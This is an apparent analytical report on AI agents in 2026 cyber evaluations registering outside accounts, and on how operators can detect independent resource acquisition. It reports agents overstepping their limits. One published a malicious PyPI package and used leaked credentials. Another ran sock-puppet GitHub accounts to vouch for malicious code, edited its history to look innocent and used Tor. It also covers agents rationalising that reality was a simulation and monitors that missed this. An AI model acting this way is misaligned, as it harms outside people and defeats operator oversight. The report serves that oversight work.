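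By action 30, the model had reached the real internet with login details it found inside the exercise. It also read in a document that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. If the model published a package under that name, the target's machine would install it. The model settled on this plan, which required a PyPI account, between actions 60 and 69.

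The model's clearest sign that the internet was real came from PyPI's registration page. At action 81, it noted that the page's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In the next action, it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, then decided that this was probably a simulation and continued.

From about action 85 to action 300, the model tried one email provider after another. It then spent roughly 260 actions looking for a phone number to register an email address with. When it couldn't find a free number, it looked for money, trying credentials for online payment companies and searching for cryptocurrency. It entered a card number that programmers use for testing into what it took to be a simulated Stripe checkout page. It also found a cryptocurrency wallet whose key it did not control, and assumed that the exercise supplied players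 with currency somewhere.

None of this produced any money. The model eventually found a free, disposable email service whose domain PyPI had not blocked, and used it to open a PyPI account. Between actions 1,395 and 1,450 it published its malicious package, which went through three versions. Fifteen outside machines installed the package before PyPI removed it, less than an hour after it appeared. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database. The session timed out while the model was preparing a second package.

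The model took more than 1,300 of its 1,881 actions (about 70%) between choosing the plan and starting to publish the package. The runs in Anthropic's assessment each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so this stage probably took at least several hours. An operator who noticed the first sign-up page would have had most of that time to stop the run before the model published anything.

Anthropic kept and later released the transcript, which covers every step. The last two columns of the table list the other traces each step would normally leave, whether or not anyone kept them.

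| Actions | Step | Result | Operator's network logs | Records held by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Reach the internet | Succeeded | Connection from the test environment to a public address | Little of use |
| 81 | Open PyPI's registration page | Met bot protection | Visit to a sign-up page | PyPI's web log |
| 85–300 | Register with email providers | Failed | Visits to several providers, submitted forms | Unfinished registrations |
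| 300–560 | Find a phone number | Failed | Visits to text-message services | Any attempted registrations |
| 300–560 | Get money for a number | Failed | Visits to payment and cryptocurrency sites | Rejected payments and logins |
| Before 1,395 | Open a disposable mailbox | Succeeded | Visit to the mailbox's site | Mailbox host's log |
| Before 1,395 | Open a PyPI account | Succeeded | Submitted form, then a return to the mailbox | PyPI's account record |
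| 1,395–1,450 | Publish the package | Succeeded | Upload to PyPI | Public package page, until PyPI removed it |

The failed payment with the test card might have been hard to find outside the transcript, because live payment pages normally reject test numbers before they reach the card issuer.

PyPI has since changed the check that let the disposable address through. Fiedler explains on the registry's blog that PyPI now looks up the reputation of each address used to register and rejects those it identifies as disposable. The new check also allowed PyPI to accept Outlook and Hotmail addresses again, which it had blocked in June 2024 after somebody used them to open accounts for a campaign of more than 160 projects. An agent in the same position now would be less likely to succeed with a disposable mailbox, but it could use an ordinary free mailbox if it managed to open one.

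Anthropic's assessment also describes a separate incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target in four runs of the same exercise. While attacking the company's systems, the model found users such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. Addresses at example.com, the reserved domain that the GPT-4 agent also used in 2023, can't receive verification messages, so these users either signed up without one or got into the database some other way. The company could have found them by searching its customer list, but according to Anthropic's July account, neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by then had noticed the activity.

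### What the model believed about its surroundings

Registering a PyPI account means something different if the model believed PyPI was a simulated part of an exercise. Anthropic's first account, on 30 July, said the model did believe this, based on its written reasoning. The model had not recognised the genuine authorities that issued its connections' security certificates, and it had treated the 2026 date on the systems as proof that they were staged. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

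Several experiments led Anthropic to revise this view in September. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said about them. Anthropic now considered the model's conduct reckless and its reasoning biased towards the conclusion that let it continue.

Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from one run by itself. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real three times, or in about 1% of its actions. It had described the evidence as simulated 72% of the time and had not addressed whether it was real in the rest.

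In another experiment, the researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. But when the model was told bluntly that the host was live on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

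The replays are stronger evidence than the model's explanations because they compare what it did under different conditions. They suggest that Mythos 5 was willing to continue while it had doubts and stopped only when the evidence was conclusive. They do not show that it secretly knew PyPI was real. Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the translation contained signs that the environment was real. The translations can contain fabrications, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

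As the model tried to register, it became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked it about this possibility. The model acknowledged it in about 88% of its answers shortly after choosing the plan, around 15% by action 250, when it was still trying email providers, and close to zero when it published the package. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise.

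In one of these exchanges, which concerned the registration itself, a researcher asked at action 81 for the probability that the target was real. The model answered 5%, then lowered this to 1% or 2% when the researcher asked why it was continuing. It argued that opening a throwaway account was not the harmful act, and said it would abort if it met identity verification that looked genuine. In the original run, however, when it had to provide a phone number, it had looked for ways to pay for one.

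Anthropic thinks the model may have learned part of this habit in training. Many training tasks use imitation websites, so a model that decides it is in a simulation is usually right. During training, Mythos 5 sometimes entered made-up card details, and once paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that the site was a sandbox. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, it justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying it was in a simulation. These examples make the search for money look more like a learned way of getting past a payment page than an interest in money. But Anthropic found no definite cause, and the rate of this behaviour fell as training went on.

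*AI Safety* (2026), an outside analysis, also argues that in many of the summer's incidents the agents sensed they were doing something bad but rationalised it. It relies on the agents' written reasoning, so it has the same weakness as Anthropic's first account.

Anthropic did not change its finding that Mythos 5 kept to its assigned exercise throughout. The September assessment adds that the model worked alone and did not try to hide evidence of its actions. METR has agreed to investigate with access to transcripts and staff.

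### Invented identities on GitHub

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two simulated networks, in which agents had to break into machines and retrieve protected data. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed the agents to use the internet so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability.

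AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. The figures count actions, not accounts, and all of Sol's registrations were part of one action.

The most serious sequence began when the agent mistakenly linked a software developer to the test network. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent was researching the developer and noticed that the developer's email address used a domain it had already seen in the test network's DNS records. It concluded that infecting the developer's public project, myNetwork, would get it into the target system. It needed a GitHub account to propose a change to the project's code.

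The agent opened an account under the name miraholt31 and submitted a change that contained malicious code. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer. The agent then joined the discussion from a second account, lbrandt-dev, posing as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Willison (2026) reproduces a figure from AISI's technical report that summarises the agent's reasoning. The agent planned to post from the second account a few minutes after replying from the first, so that the second comment would look independent.

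The second account was fairly convincing. Demir told Reuters that the two accounts' replies had raised doubts about the warning, until running the code in an isolated environment confirmed that it was malicious. Demir had not realised that the accounts belonged to an AI agent. GitHub makes each account's creation date public, so anyone suspicious of the second reviewer could have checked how new the account was. A recent date would have made the endorsement less persuasive, though it would not have revealed that the reviewer was an AI agent.

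The agent also created email addresses and wrote to two developers under invented names. Some of its messages included malicious downloads. The developer of myNetwork rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the attempts caused real harm.

Sources differ on how many accounts the agent opened. The passage of the technical report that Willison quotes mentions one GitHub account and then a second. The institute's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026), refers to several fake accounts. The security company NSFOCUS says in its summary, *AI Security Incident Case*, that the agent created them in bulk, but AISI's own post describes nothing on that scale. The invented email senders may explain part of the difference. Two is the safest minimum for the attack on myNetwork.

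SC Media reports that GitHub suspended one account after an agent used it to create several malicious repositories, and that the agent appealed. The appeal is stronger evidence than the registration that the agent wanted to keep an account, because an agent that needed GitHub for a single step could have opened another account or given up. But the appeal does not show that the agent had any use for the account beyond the exercise. An operator could have found the appeal in the transcript, and GitHub would normally have emailed notice of the suspension to the account's address.

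The agents' instructions may have encouraged them to look outside the test. Some agents received the instructions for the easier network while working on the harder one, and wrongly concluded that no permitted solution existed. The test prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. UK AISI does not think the faulty instructions fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent did similar things even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

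The agent's beliefs are also unclear in this case. In its reasoning, it called the people it was deceiving "personas", so AISI's follow-up study treats it as a core hypothesis that the agent believed they were simulated. Anthropic saw something similar when it imitated the summer's incidents in a simulation. In 24% of the runs where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. In the other 76%, it treated everything as simulated.

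Anthropic acknowledges that such imitations have a built-in problem, because a model that concludes it is in a simulation is correct. AISI's follow-up study also used simulated responses. But Mythos 5 had less reason to assume a simulation in AISI's test than in Anthropic's, because AISI had deliberately given it internet access, while Anthropic had told it in the prompt that it had none.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's registrations with six services

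Sol opened its accounts for a more technical purpose. OpenAI (2026) reports that it used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public, and registered with outside DNS and tunnelling providers. Noqta's news summary, *UK AI Security Institute* (2026), reports six services, including dynamic DNS.

Sol was running a DNS server on its test machine, loaded with malicious data designed to exploit a known weakness in software on the target network. The attack could work only if a lookup from that network reached the server. The server therefore needed a public address, which a tunnel can supply, and probably a domain name that directed lookups to it, which a DNS provider can supply. One server does not need six accounts, so Sol probably opened some of them as alternatives.

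The set-up failed because Sol's server used a non-standard port (the number that identifies which program on a machine should receive a message). Lookup servers normally contact port 53, and the DNS records that direct them to another server cannot specify a different port. OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real lookup server contacted Sol's. The tunnel and server disappeared when the evaluation ended, but the accounts at the six providers would normally have remained unless somebody closed them.

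### The anonymity-network alert

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, an anonymity network that relays traffic through a series of volunteers' computers. The website receiving the traffic, GitHub, would have seen the address of the last relay instead of the test machine's. AISI could see its machine connecting to Tor because the Tor Project publishes a list of its relays, which usually lets a network detect Tor traffic that starts on it.

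The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code change. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the affected machines within an hour of the alert. It also suspended staff access to its most capable models. But the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, and the timeline Willison reproduces for the attack on myNetwork covers 34.5 hours. Even if AISI's intervention ended that attack, the agent must have worked on it for more than a day before the alert.

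The alert may have been indirectly connected to a registration. UK AISI says the agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions, and SC Media says it used Tor and other proxies when creating false GitHub accounts. But it was the use of Tor that triggered the alert. Downloading a file over Tor would have triggered it too, and the monitoring might have missed the agent completely if every sign-up had gone over AISI's ordinary connection. AISI says it had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran.

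The earliest useful trace of the sign-up was probably a visit to an email provider, because GitHub asks new users to confirm an email address. AISI had allowed internet access for downloading tools, which does not require a mailbox, so a lookup of an email provider's domain would have been unusual. Even a DNS log would have shown it.

The GitHub registrations would have been harder to distinguish from normal work. Many hacking tools are on GitHub, so AISI could expect its agents to connect to the site throughout the test. AISI would have needed a decrypting proxy to see the submitted sign-up form, as with the code host in the invented log.

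Sol's registrations would have stood out more, because an agent attacking a private network has little ordinary reason to visit several DNS and tunnelling providers in one run. The published rules for tunnels and dynamic DNS might have caught some of these visits, depending on which companies Sol used. Even a simple alert for the second or third new provider in a run could have prompted someone to read the transcript.

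NSFOCUS lists several registrations from one source as a warning sign of attacks like these. The operator can use this sign more easily than the website can, because the operator can see every connection leave the same machine. GitHub may see registrations arrive from different Tor relays and have no obvious reason to link them.

### The steps the agents completed

Both incidents mainly match the early steps of the replication tests. The table compares the registrations with the steps in those tests. "Not reported" means the published accounts do not describe an attempt.

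| Test step | Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | Mythos 5 in AISI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a mailbox | Completed after many failures | Completed | Not reported |
| Get a phone number | Failed | Not reported | Not reported |
| Get money | Failed | Not reported | Not reported |
| Open an account with the service it wanted | Completed with PyPI | Completed with GitHub, at least twice | Completed with six providers, according to Noqta |
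| Pass a formal identity check | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Rent a machine | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported; used a tunnel to its test machine |
| Install a copy of itself elsewhere | Did not try | Not reported | Not reported |
| Keep the resource working | PyPI removed the package in under an hour | GitHub suspended an account; the agent appealed | The server never worked as intended |

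The most obvious change since 2023 is persistence. Kinniment and colleagues' GPT-4 agent tried two hosting companies and got stuck on both sites. Mythos 5 was refused many more times and kept trying for hundreds of actions. It also completed a real registration that required getting past bot protection and email verification, which none of the earlier agents had managed.

RepliBench simulates text messages, so it may understate how hard it is for an agent to get a phone number. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 could not get a real number and succeeded only because it found an email service that did not ask for one. It also failed to find money, and without money, the skill with cryptocurrency transactions that models showed in RepliBench is of little help.

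The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) trends report charts basic precursor skills separately from simplified self-replication. Under that division, the registrations in both incidents count as precursors. Mythos 5 did not try to copy itself in Anthropic's test, and AISI says that none of its agents tried to break out of the test environment. No agent is known to have used any of the accounts to get a machine that could run a copy of itself.

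It is harder to say whether the agents meant any resource to outlast the task. In Anthropic's case, there is no sign that they did. Mythos 5 used the mailbox to open the PyPI account, then used that account to publish packages for the exercise. A disposable mailbox is also a poor choice for an account someone wants to keep, because the owner may lose access to the mailbox and be unable to reset the account's password.

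In AISI's test, at least some accounts outlasted the run that created them. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and left instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Agents in other runs found the instructions and followed them. Ending only the first run would have left the accounts available to those agents.

That comes close to the definition of an independent resource, but every agent known to have used the accounts was running on AISI's machines. When AISI stopped all the runs, no known agent was left to log in, and GitHub then helped to remove what the agents had left. The instructions offered help with the same challenge, so the agent seems to have intended the accounts to last beyond its own run but not beyond the exercise.

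## How strongly a new account points to independent acquisition

An operator that finds an unexpected registration needs to judge whether an agent is acquiring independent resources or the account has a more ordinary explanation. The probability of independent acquisition depends on how rare it is overall, as well as on how suspicious the account looks.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Let A mean that a run involves independent acquisition, and R that the agent registers an external account during the run. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of A once the operator has seen R:

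P(A | R) = P(R | A) × P(A) / [P(R | A) × P(A) + P(R | not A) × P(not A)].

P(A) is the base rate, the share of all runs that involve independent acquisition. P(R | A) is the share of those runs in which the agent registers an account, and P(R | not A) is the share of the remaining runs in which it does.

Every figure in this example is an assumption, because nobody has measured these quantities. An operator has 10,000 runs, of which 10 involve independent acquisition. The agent registers an account in 8 of those 10 runs and in 2% of the other 9,990, usually in the latter case because the task seemed to need one.

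| | Registered an account | Did not register | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent acquisition | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Innocent | About 200 | About 9,790 | 9,990 |

Of the 208 or so runs with a registration, 8 involve acquisition, which is about 4%. The operator has still learned something, because the chance was 0.1% before. The change is easier to see in odds:

odds after = odds before × P(R | A) / P(R | not A).

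The ratio on the right is 0.8 / 0.02 = 40, so a registration moves the odds from 1:999 to about 1:25.

The operator can make its alarms more reliable by counting only accounts that nobody requested, whose password the agent alone holds, and for which the agent gave a false identity. Suppose 6 of the 10 acquiring runs meet all three conditions, along with 0.05% of the innocent ones, or about 5 runs. The ratio then rises from 40 to 1,200, and 6 out of 11 alarms, or about 55%, are genuine.

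However, the stricter rule misses 4 of the 10 acquiring runs instead of 2. The registrations it discards are still weak evidence of acquisition. Two of those roughly 197 runs involve acquisition, which is about 1%, or ten times the base rate.

Seeing no registration is weaker evidence against independent acquisition than it looks. It multiplies the odds by 0.2 / 0.98, which cuts them only to about a fifth. An operator that judged every run without a registration innocent would be right 99.98% of the time, but it would be right 99.9% of the time if it judged every run innocent without reading any logs. Incomplete logs weaken this evidence further. If the operator notices only half of all registrations, whatever their cause, seeing one still multiplies the odds by 40, but seeing none cuts them only to about three-fifths.

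### The base-rate argument about intrusion alarms

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) describes this problem in computer security, beginning with the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people outnumber the real cases. People tend to overlook this, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

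Axelsson then imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. A detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be genuine. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are still genuine. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are genuine, even if the detector catches every intrusion.

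The same is true of registrations. If all 10 acquiring runs in the example registered an account instead of 8, the chance that a registration meant acquisition would rise from about 4% to 5%. Halving the number of registrations by the other runs, with the acquiring runs still at 8, would raise it to about 7%.

The 2% in the example also counts only genuine registrations. A detection rule can wrongly flag other requests, such as the newsletter subscription in the invented log, and this is more likely to happen in a long run. If a typical run makes 500 web requests, a rule that wrongly flags 1 request in 25,000 will raise a false alarm in about 2% of runs.

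Detection also depends on the people who respond to alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. About 45% of the alarms under the stricter rule are false, close to that rate. Staff could properly check eleven alarms in 10,000 runs, but Axelsson thought that staff would learn to ignore unreliable alarms even when they had time to investigate them all.

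One option is to wait before responding to an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies for how long to wait, since acting on every alarm is too costly and ignoring alarms makes the system useless. Waiting suits a slow registration like Claude Mythos 5's much better than a purchase that takes three seconds. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues for analysing false alarms as deeply as real ones. An operator that did this with its innocent registrations could replace the assumed 2% with its own figure.

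### How far the answer depends on the base rate

Axelsson admitted that the probabilities in the argument were subjective, and the probabilities used here have the same weakness. The table keeps the ratios of 40 and 1,200 and changes only the base rate.

| Runs involving independent acquisition | Chance of acquisition after any registration | Chance if the registration meets all three conditions |
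|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 29% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 55% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04% | 1% |

Real data suggest that base rates vary widely depending on where one looks. After its first search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from cybersecurity and many other kinds of tests and training. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which covered seven runs, and nothing else as severe. About one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts was therefore part of a serious incident.

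UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, or 8%. An operator running similar hacking tests should start from a much higher base rate of misconduct than a company whose agents update web pages.

Both counts are of harmful or unsanctioned conduct, though, and neither organisation has established a case of independent acquisition. If something has not happened in n independent trials, a common rule of thumb is that the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. For 122 runs that is 2.5%, which is too loose to help much, and runs of one challenge by a few models aren't really independent trials.

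### Why innocent registrations are becoming common

The share of innocent runs that register an account is the assumption most likely to go out of date. During 2026, many companies have removed the steps that used to stop agents from signing up, because they want agents to choose their services. If the share rose from 2% to 10%, fewer than 1% of registrations would come from agents acquiring independent resources.

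Some systems that let agents open accounts ask the user first. OSIR's *Your AI Agent Can Now Buy the Domain Too* (2026) describes an assistant that finds an available domain name, quotes the price, and asks the user to confirm. Once the user agrees, the registrar registers the name to the user. TrekMail's *Let an AI Agent Buy and Set Up Email for You* describes a similar arrangement for mailboxes, in which an approved agent opens and pays for the account while the owner keeps control of access and payment. Cloudflare's system, launched in April, requires the user to accept the terms of service. Cloudflare is one of the providers in Stripe's catalogue. Stripe counted 49 of them in June and now advertises more than 60.

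Other services let the agent register straight away and ask a person to take over the account later. MotherDuck's *I let an agent sign itself up to a cloud data warehouse* describes an August demonstration with an agent whose only instruction was to load a public weather dataset and show how temperatures across the EU had changed. The agent opened an account without anyone entering an email address or card number, then loaded the data and drew a chart. Until a person claims the account, it belongs to an anonymous organisation and the agent holds the access key.

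MotherDuck sells the warehouse, so it had a commercial reason to make sign-up easy, but other companies do this too. Its article also lists Neon, which gives an agent a database that expires after 72 hours unless somebody claims it, and AgentMail, which gives an agent a mailbox. The new mailbox can write only to the agent's own user until that user confirms a six-digit code. AgentMail presents the email a user might wake up to, from an agent that now has its own inbox, as a pleasant surprise. Nylas sells mailboxes specifically so that agents can sign up for other services and read the verification messages.

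In June, *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* (Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque) announced a feature in which the software itself prompts the agent to register. When an agent tries to publish a program with Cloudflare's command-line tool without logging in, the tool prints a message explaining how to use a temporary account. In the paper's example, the user asks for a simple web page and tells the agent not to ask questions. The agent reads the message, opens the account and publishes the page. The user never mentioned an account, but the agent did what the tool's makers intended.

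A temporary account is of little use to an agent seeking independence. According to Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)*, the company deletes the account and everything in it unless a person signs in and claims it within 60 minutes, and limits how often anyone can create one.

A shared method for registering agents may be emerging. WorkOS's *Agent Registration with Auth.md* (2026) introduced a text file in which a service explains to agents how to register. The agent's provider can vouch for the user, the user can pass on a code sent by email, or the agent can start anonymously with limited access. Adoption was small in late August, when Lumar rated it as "early pilots". Cloudflare, which helped to launch the method, said in its own *auth.md* file that it did not yet support such registrations.

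Payments by agents are growing fast from a low base. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that daily spending through Stripe's wallet for agents rose almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November. Stripe did not publish the amounts. More than 40% of the latest week's spending was on travel. At Uber, agents booked only about 500 of roughly 320 million trips and orders in a week. Innocent registrations will probably increase much sooner for operators whose agents write software than for those whose agents answer customers' questions.

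A few projects aim to let agents act without any human involvement. Purple Flea's *How AI Agents Are Registering Their Own Domain Names* advertises domains that agents can buy with cryptocurrency without anyone's approval. Morrison's *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals* (2026) describes a way for an agent with no person or organisation behind it to register and receive payment. This is one person's proposal, not a standard, but an account opened under it could not be delegated, because nobody would own it.

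### The AWS sign-up and ordinary agents that set off alarms

Unrequested registrations have also surprised people who were not trying out a new sign-up service. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) reports that Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a computer problem. The agent fixed it and also signed him up for Amazon cloud services he had not requested. Posta wasn't sure what else it had done. In a second case, Claude fixed a computer for the husband of the company's chief executive and also changed other settings, which he discovered only days later.

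Solo.io told these stories while promoting a free tool for supervising agents. The article omits the details that matter most here: which services the agent chose, whether it opened a new account or added services to an old one, and who would have paid. The agent signed up Posta rather than an invented person, so Posta could presumably cancel the services. If so, the case meets only one of the three conditions in the worked example.

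Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* offers broader evidence that harmless agents can look hostile. The security company examined a week of records from June 2026 from Windows machines on which AI coding agents had triggered its detection rules. Among rules that block an action, 56.2% of hits concerned access to stored passwords and similar secrets, and 28.8% concerned running programs in suspicious ways. Hits on rules that only record an action more often concerned attempts to avoid detection (38.5%) or communication of the kind attackers use to control a machine (34.0%).

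Many of the causes were mundane. One popular add-on decrypted saved browser data so that Claude Code could automate a browsing session. OpenAI's Codex was trying to install Python from the official website, and when Sophos blocked its first download method, it switched to another. Attackers favour both methods. Sophos notes that such switching used to distinguish a human attacker from a simple script. Operators should therefore be careful about treating an agent's persistence at a sign-up page as a sign of intent.

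Sophos did not look at account registrations. Its percentages are shares of the rule hits, not the fraction of agent sessions that caused an alarm, so nobody can put them into Bayes' rule. Sophos calls the study a short first look. It also thinks some of the rules should keep blocking agents, because decrypting saved passwords is risky whoever does it.

### Features that raise or lower suspicion

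The best innocent explanation for a new account is that a user explicitly told the agent to open that account. The lack of such an instruction is now only weak evidence of independent acquisition, because an agent may set up a data warehouse for a user who asked only for a weather chart. A registration that violates an instruction is much more suspicious, because the agent had a clear chance to stop and did not take it.

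Control of the credentials is more directly relevant to independence. An operator that has the password, or can reset it through its own mailbox, can close the account. With the newer services, the agent often holds the only key at first, so the operator needs to find the claim link. Cloudflare advises treating this link like a password because anyone who has it can become the owner. An agent that gives the link to its user hands over control. If the link goes to an address that the operator does not recognise, somebody else may take over the account.

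Payment can also tie an account to its owner. With Anthropic's small-business app, described in The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet*, the owner approves each purchase before the agent pays with a virtual card. The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* reports that companies can also let agents move money between accounts and decide which transfers need a person's approval. An unexpected purchase with money the operator controls may be a costly mistake, but the operator can stop paying. Money that the agent earned, or holds in a wallet whose key the operator lacks, is far more worrying because it could keep a server running after the operator cut the agent off. A free account provides no evidence either way.

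A false identity is harder to explain innocently than a missing one. Several of the new services don't ask for a name, so an anonymous account may be normal. Inventing a person takes an extra step, but agents sometimes invent details carelessly, as the CRUX agent did with a phone number. The worked example's estimate that 0.05% of innocent runs meet all three conditions may therefore be too low. If the rate were 0.5%, the chance of acquisition would fall from 55% to about 11%.

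Telling the user about a new account counts against independent acquisition more than silence counts for it, because agents often leave things out of their summaries. In Solo.io's second story, the user found out only days later about changes that seem to have been harmless. Deliberate concealment is stronger evidence than silence. In UK AISI's test, when somebody publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look innocent and considered continuing under a new identity. It was hiding from the people on GitHub, but its operator could still read everything in the transcript.

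The number of new accounts matters less than what they provide together. The sign-up chain often requires two or three accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol used six providers, by Noqta's count, but their services overlapped. A mailbox, a funded wallet and a rented server would be more worrying than six tunnel accounts, because together they are most of what a copy of the agent would need. Two accounts on the same site under different names usually indicate deception. In the exchange that Willison reproduces, the agent used its first GitHub account to thank the second for its "independent verification".

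An account that the agent keeps using after the task ends comes closest to the definition of an independent resource. A login from an unknown machine a week after the operator shut down the run would be hard to explain as anything else, unless somebody had stolen the password. Reuse on the operator's own machines is weaker evidence. Cloudflare's tool, for example, stores a temporary account's details on the computer and reuses them while they remain valid, so a second agent could use the first one's account within the hour without planning to.

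These features tend to occur together, so an operator should not multiply their separate ratios together. An agent that invents a person will normally also invent a password, so counting both in full would treat one decision as two pieces of evidence. The worked example avoids this by estimating how often all three conditions occur in the same run.

### Overreach or a bid for independence

People who study these cases disagree about what an account means if the agent opened it only to finish its task. Some see this as overreach, in which the agent takes more than it was offered because it is trying too hard to follow instructions. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", which fits this view because a genie carries out someone else's wish.

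The evidence about motive from the summer's incidents mostly suggests that the agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks. UK AISI concluded that its agent acted to complete the exercise, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. One of Anthropic's experiments fits this explanation particularly well. Researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. An agent pursuing a secret goal might also stop when reminded, to avoid suspicion, but the steep drop after three turns looks more like an agent continuing what it had already started than one hiding a goal.

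The other view is that the motive makes little difference because the resource is the same. A working mailbox can receive verification messages for any later purpose, whether the agent opened it to win an exercise or to escape. NHIMG, writing about mailboxes for agents, makes the related point that the important factor is how much a new identity can do in the outside world before anyone has established trust in it. UK AISI's case also supports this view, because the agent that opened the GitHub accounts had no control over what later agents did with them.

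Judging an account by the agent's motive also requires knowing that motive. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's insistence that everything was simulated would have misled the monitors too. An operator could make the same mistake by dismissing accounts whenever the agent gives a task-related reason for them.

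But the second view is a poor guide if it means that every such account is a step towards escape. The GitHub accounts in UK AISI's test met all three conditions in the worked example, yet the agent used them for the exercise. A stricter alarm would have correctly signalled that something serious was happening but misidentified it.

The two views answer different questions. The agent's motive helps predict what it will do next and whether it would do the same on another task. Control determines whether the operator can end the agent's access. The definition of an independent resource depends only on control, so an account can qualify even if the agent opened it out of misplaced diligence. Concluding that the agent is trying to become independent requires separate evidence of its motive.

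### A graded scale

Control is easier to check than motive, so an operator could grade each account by control first and record the apparent motive separately. The scale below is an untested proposal.

| Grade | What the operator finds | Example | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user or company requested or approved the account, and owns and pays for it | A domain bought through OSIR after the user confirmed | Delegated account |
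| 1 | Nobody requested it, but the agent reported it and the user can claim it or let it expire | A MotherDuck warehouse opened for a weather chart | Ordinary use of a service built for agents |
| 2 | Nobody requested it, and the agent did not report it or gave false details, but the operator can close it | Posta's Amazon services, as far as Smith describes them | Overreach |
| 3 | The agent chose the credentials, nobody else has claimed the account, and it could outlast the run | Mythos 5's GitHub accounts in UK AISI's test | Possible independent resource |
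| 4 | Something beyond the operator's reach uses the account, or the account pays for or hosts a copy of the agent elsewhere | No known case | Independent acquisition |

An account that fits two descriptions should get the higher grade unless the agent has reported it and the agent's user can take it over. That exception keeps accounts on the new claim-later services at grade 1. The GitHub accounts belong near the top of grade 3 because other agents reused them, though only from UK AISI's own machines.

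The grade does not measure harm. Mythos 5 attacked real people from accounts at grade 3, but an agent could do as much harm with a fully approved account at grade 0.

Grades can also change as the operator learns more. The registrar account in the invented log would start at grade 2, because the company had asked only for an update to its documentation and nobody had reported a new account. If the transcript showed that the agent had registered under the company's name and mentioned the account in its final message, the grade would fall to 1. If it had instead used a fake name and a throwaway mailbox, the grade would rise to 3 and stay there until the operator used the password in the transcript to take over the account.

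## Acquiring resources without registering an account

The scale above grades accounts that an agent has opened, but an agent can also acquire resources without registering. It can use somebody else's account, write on a public website or get more out of the access its operator has given it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained storage, a traffic relay and control of another company's servers, apparently without opening any new accounts on outside services.

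### Existing accounts in the Hugging Face incident

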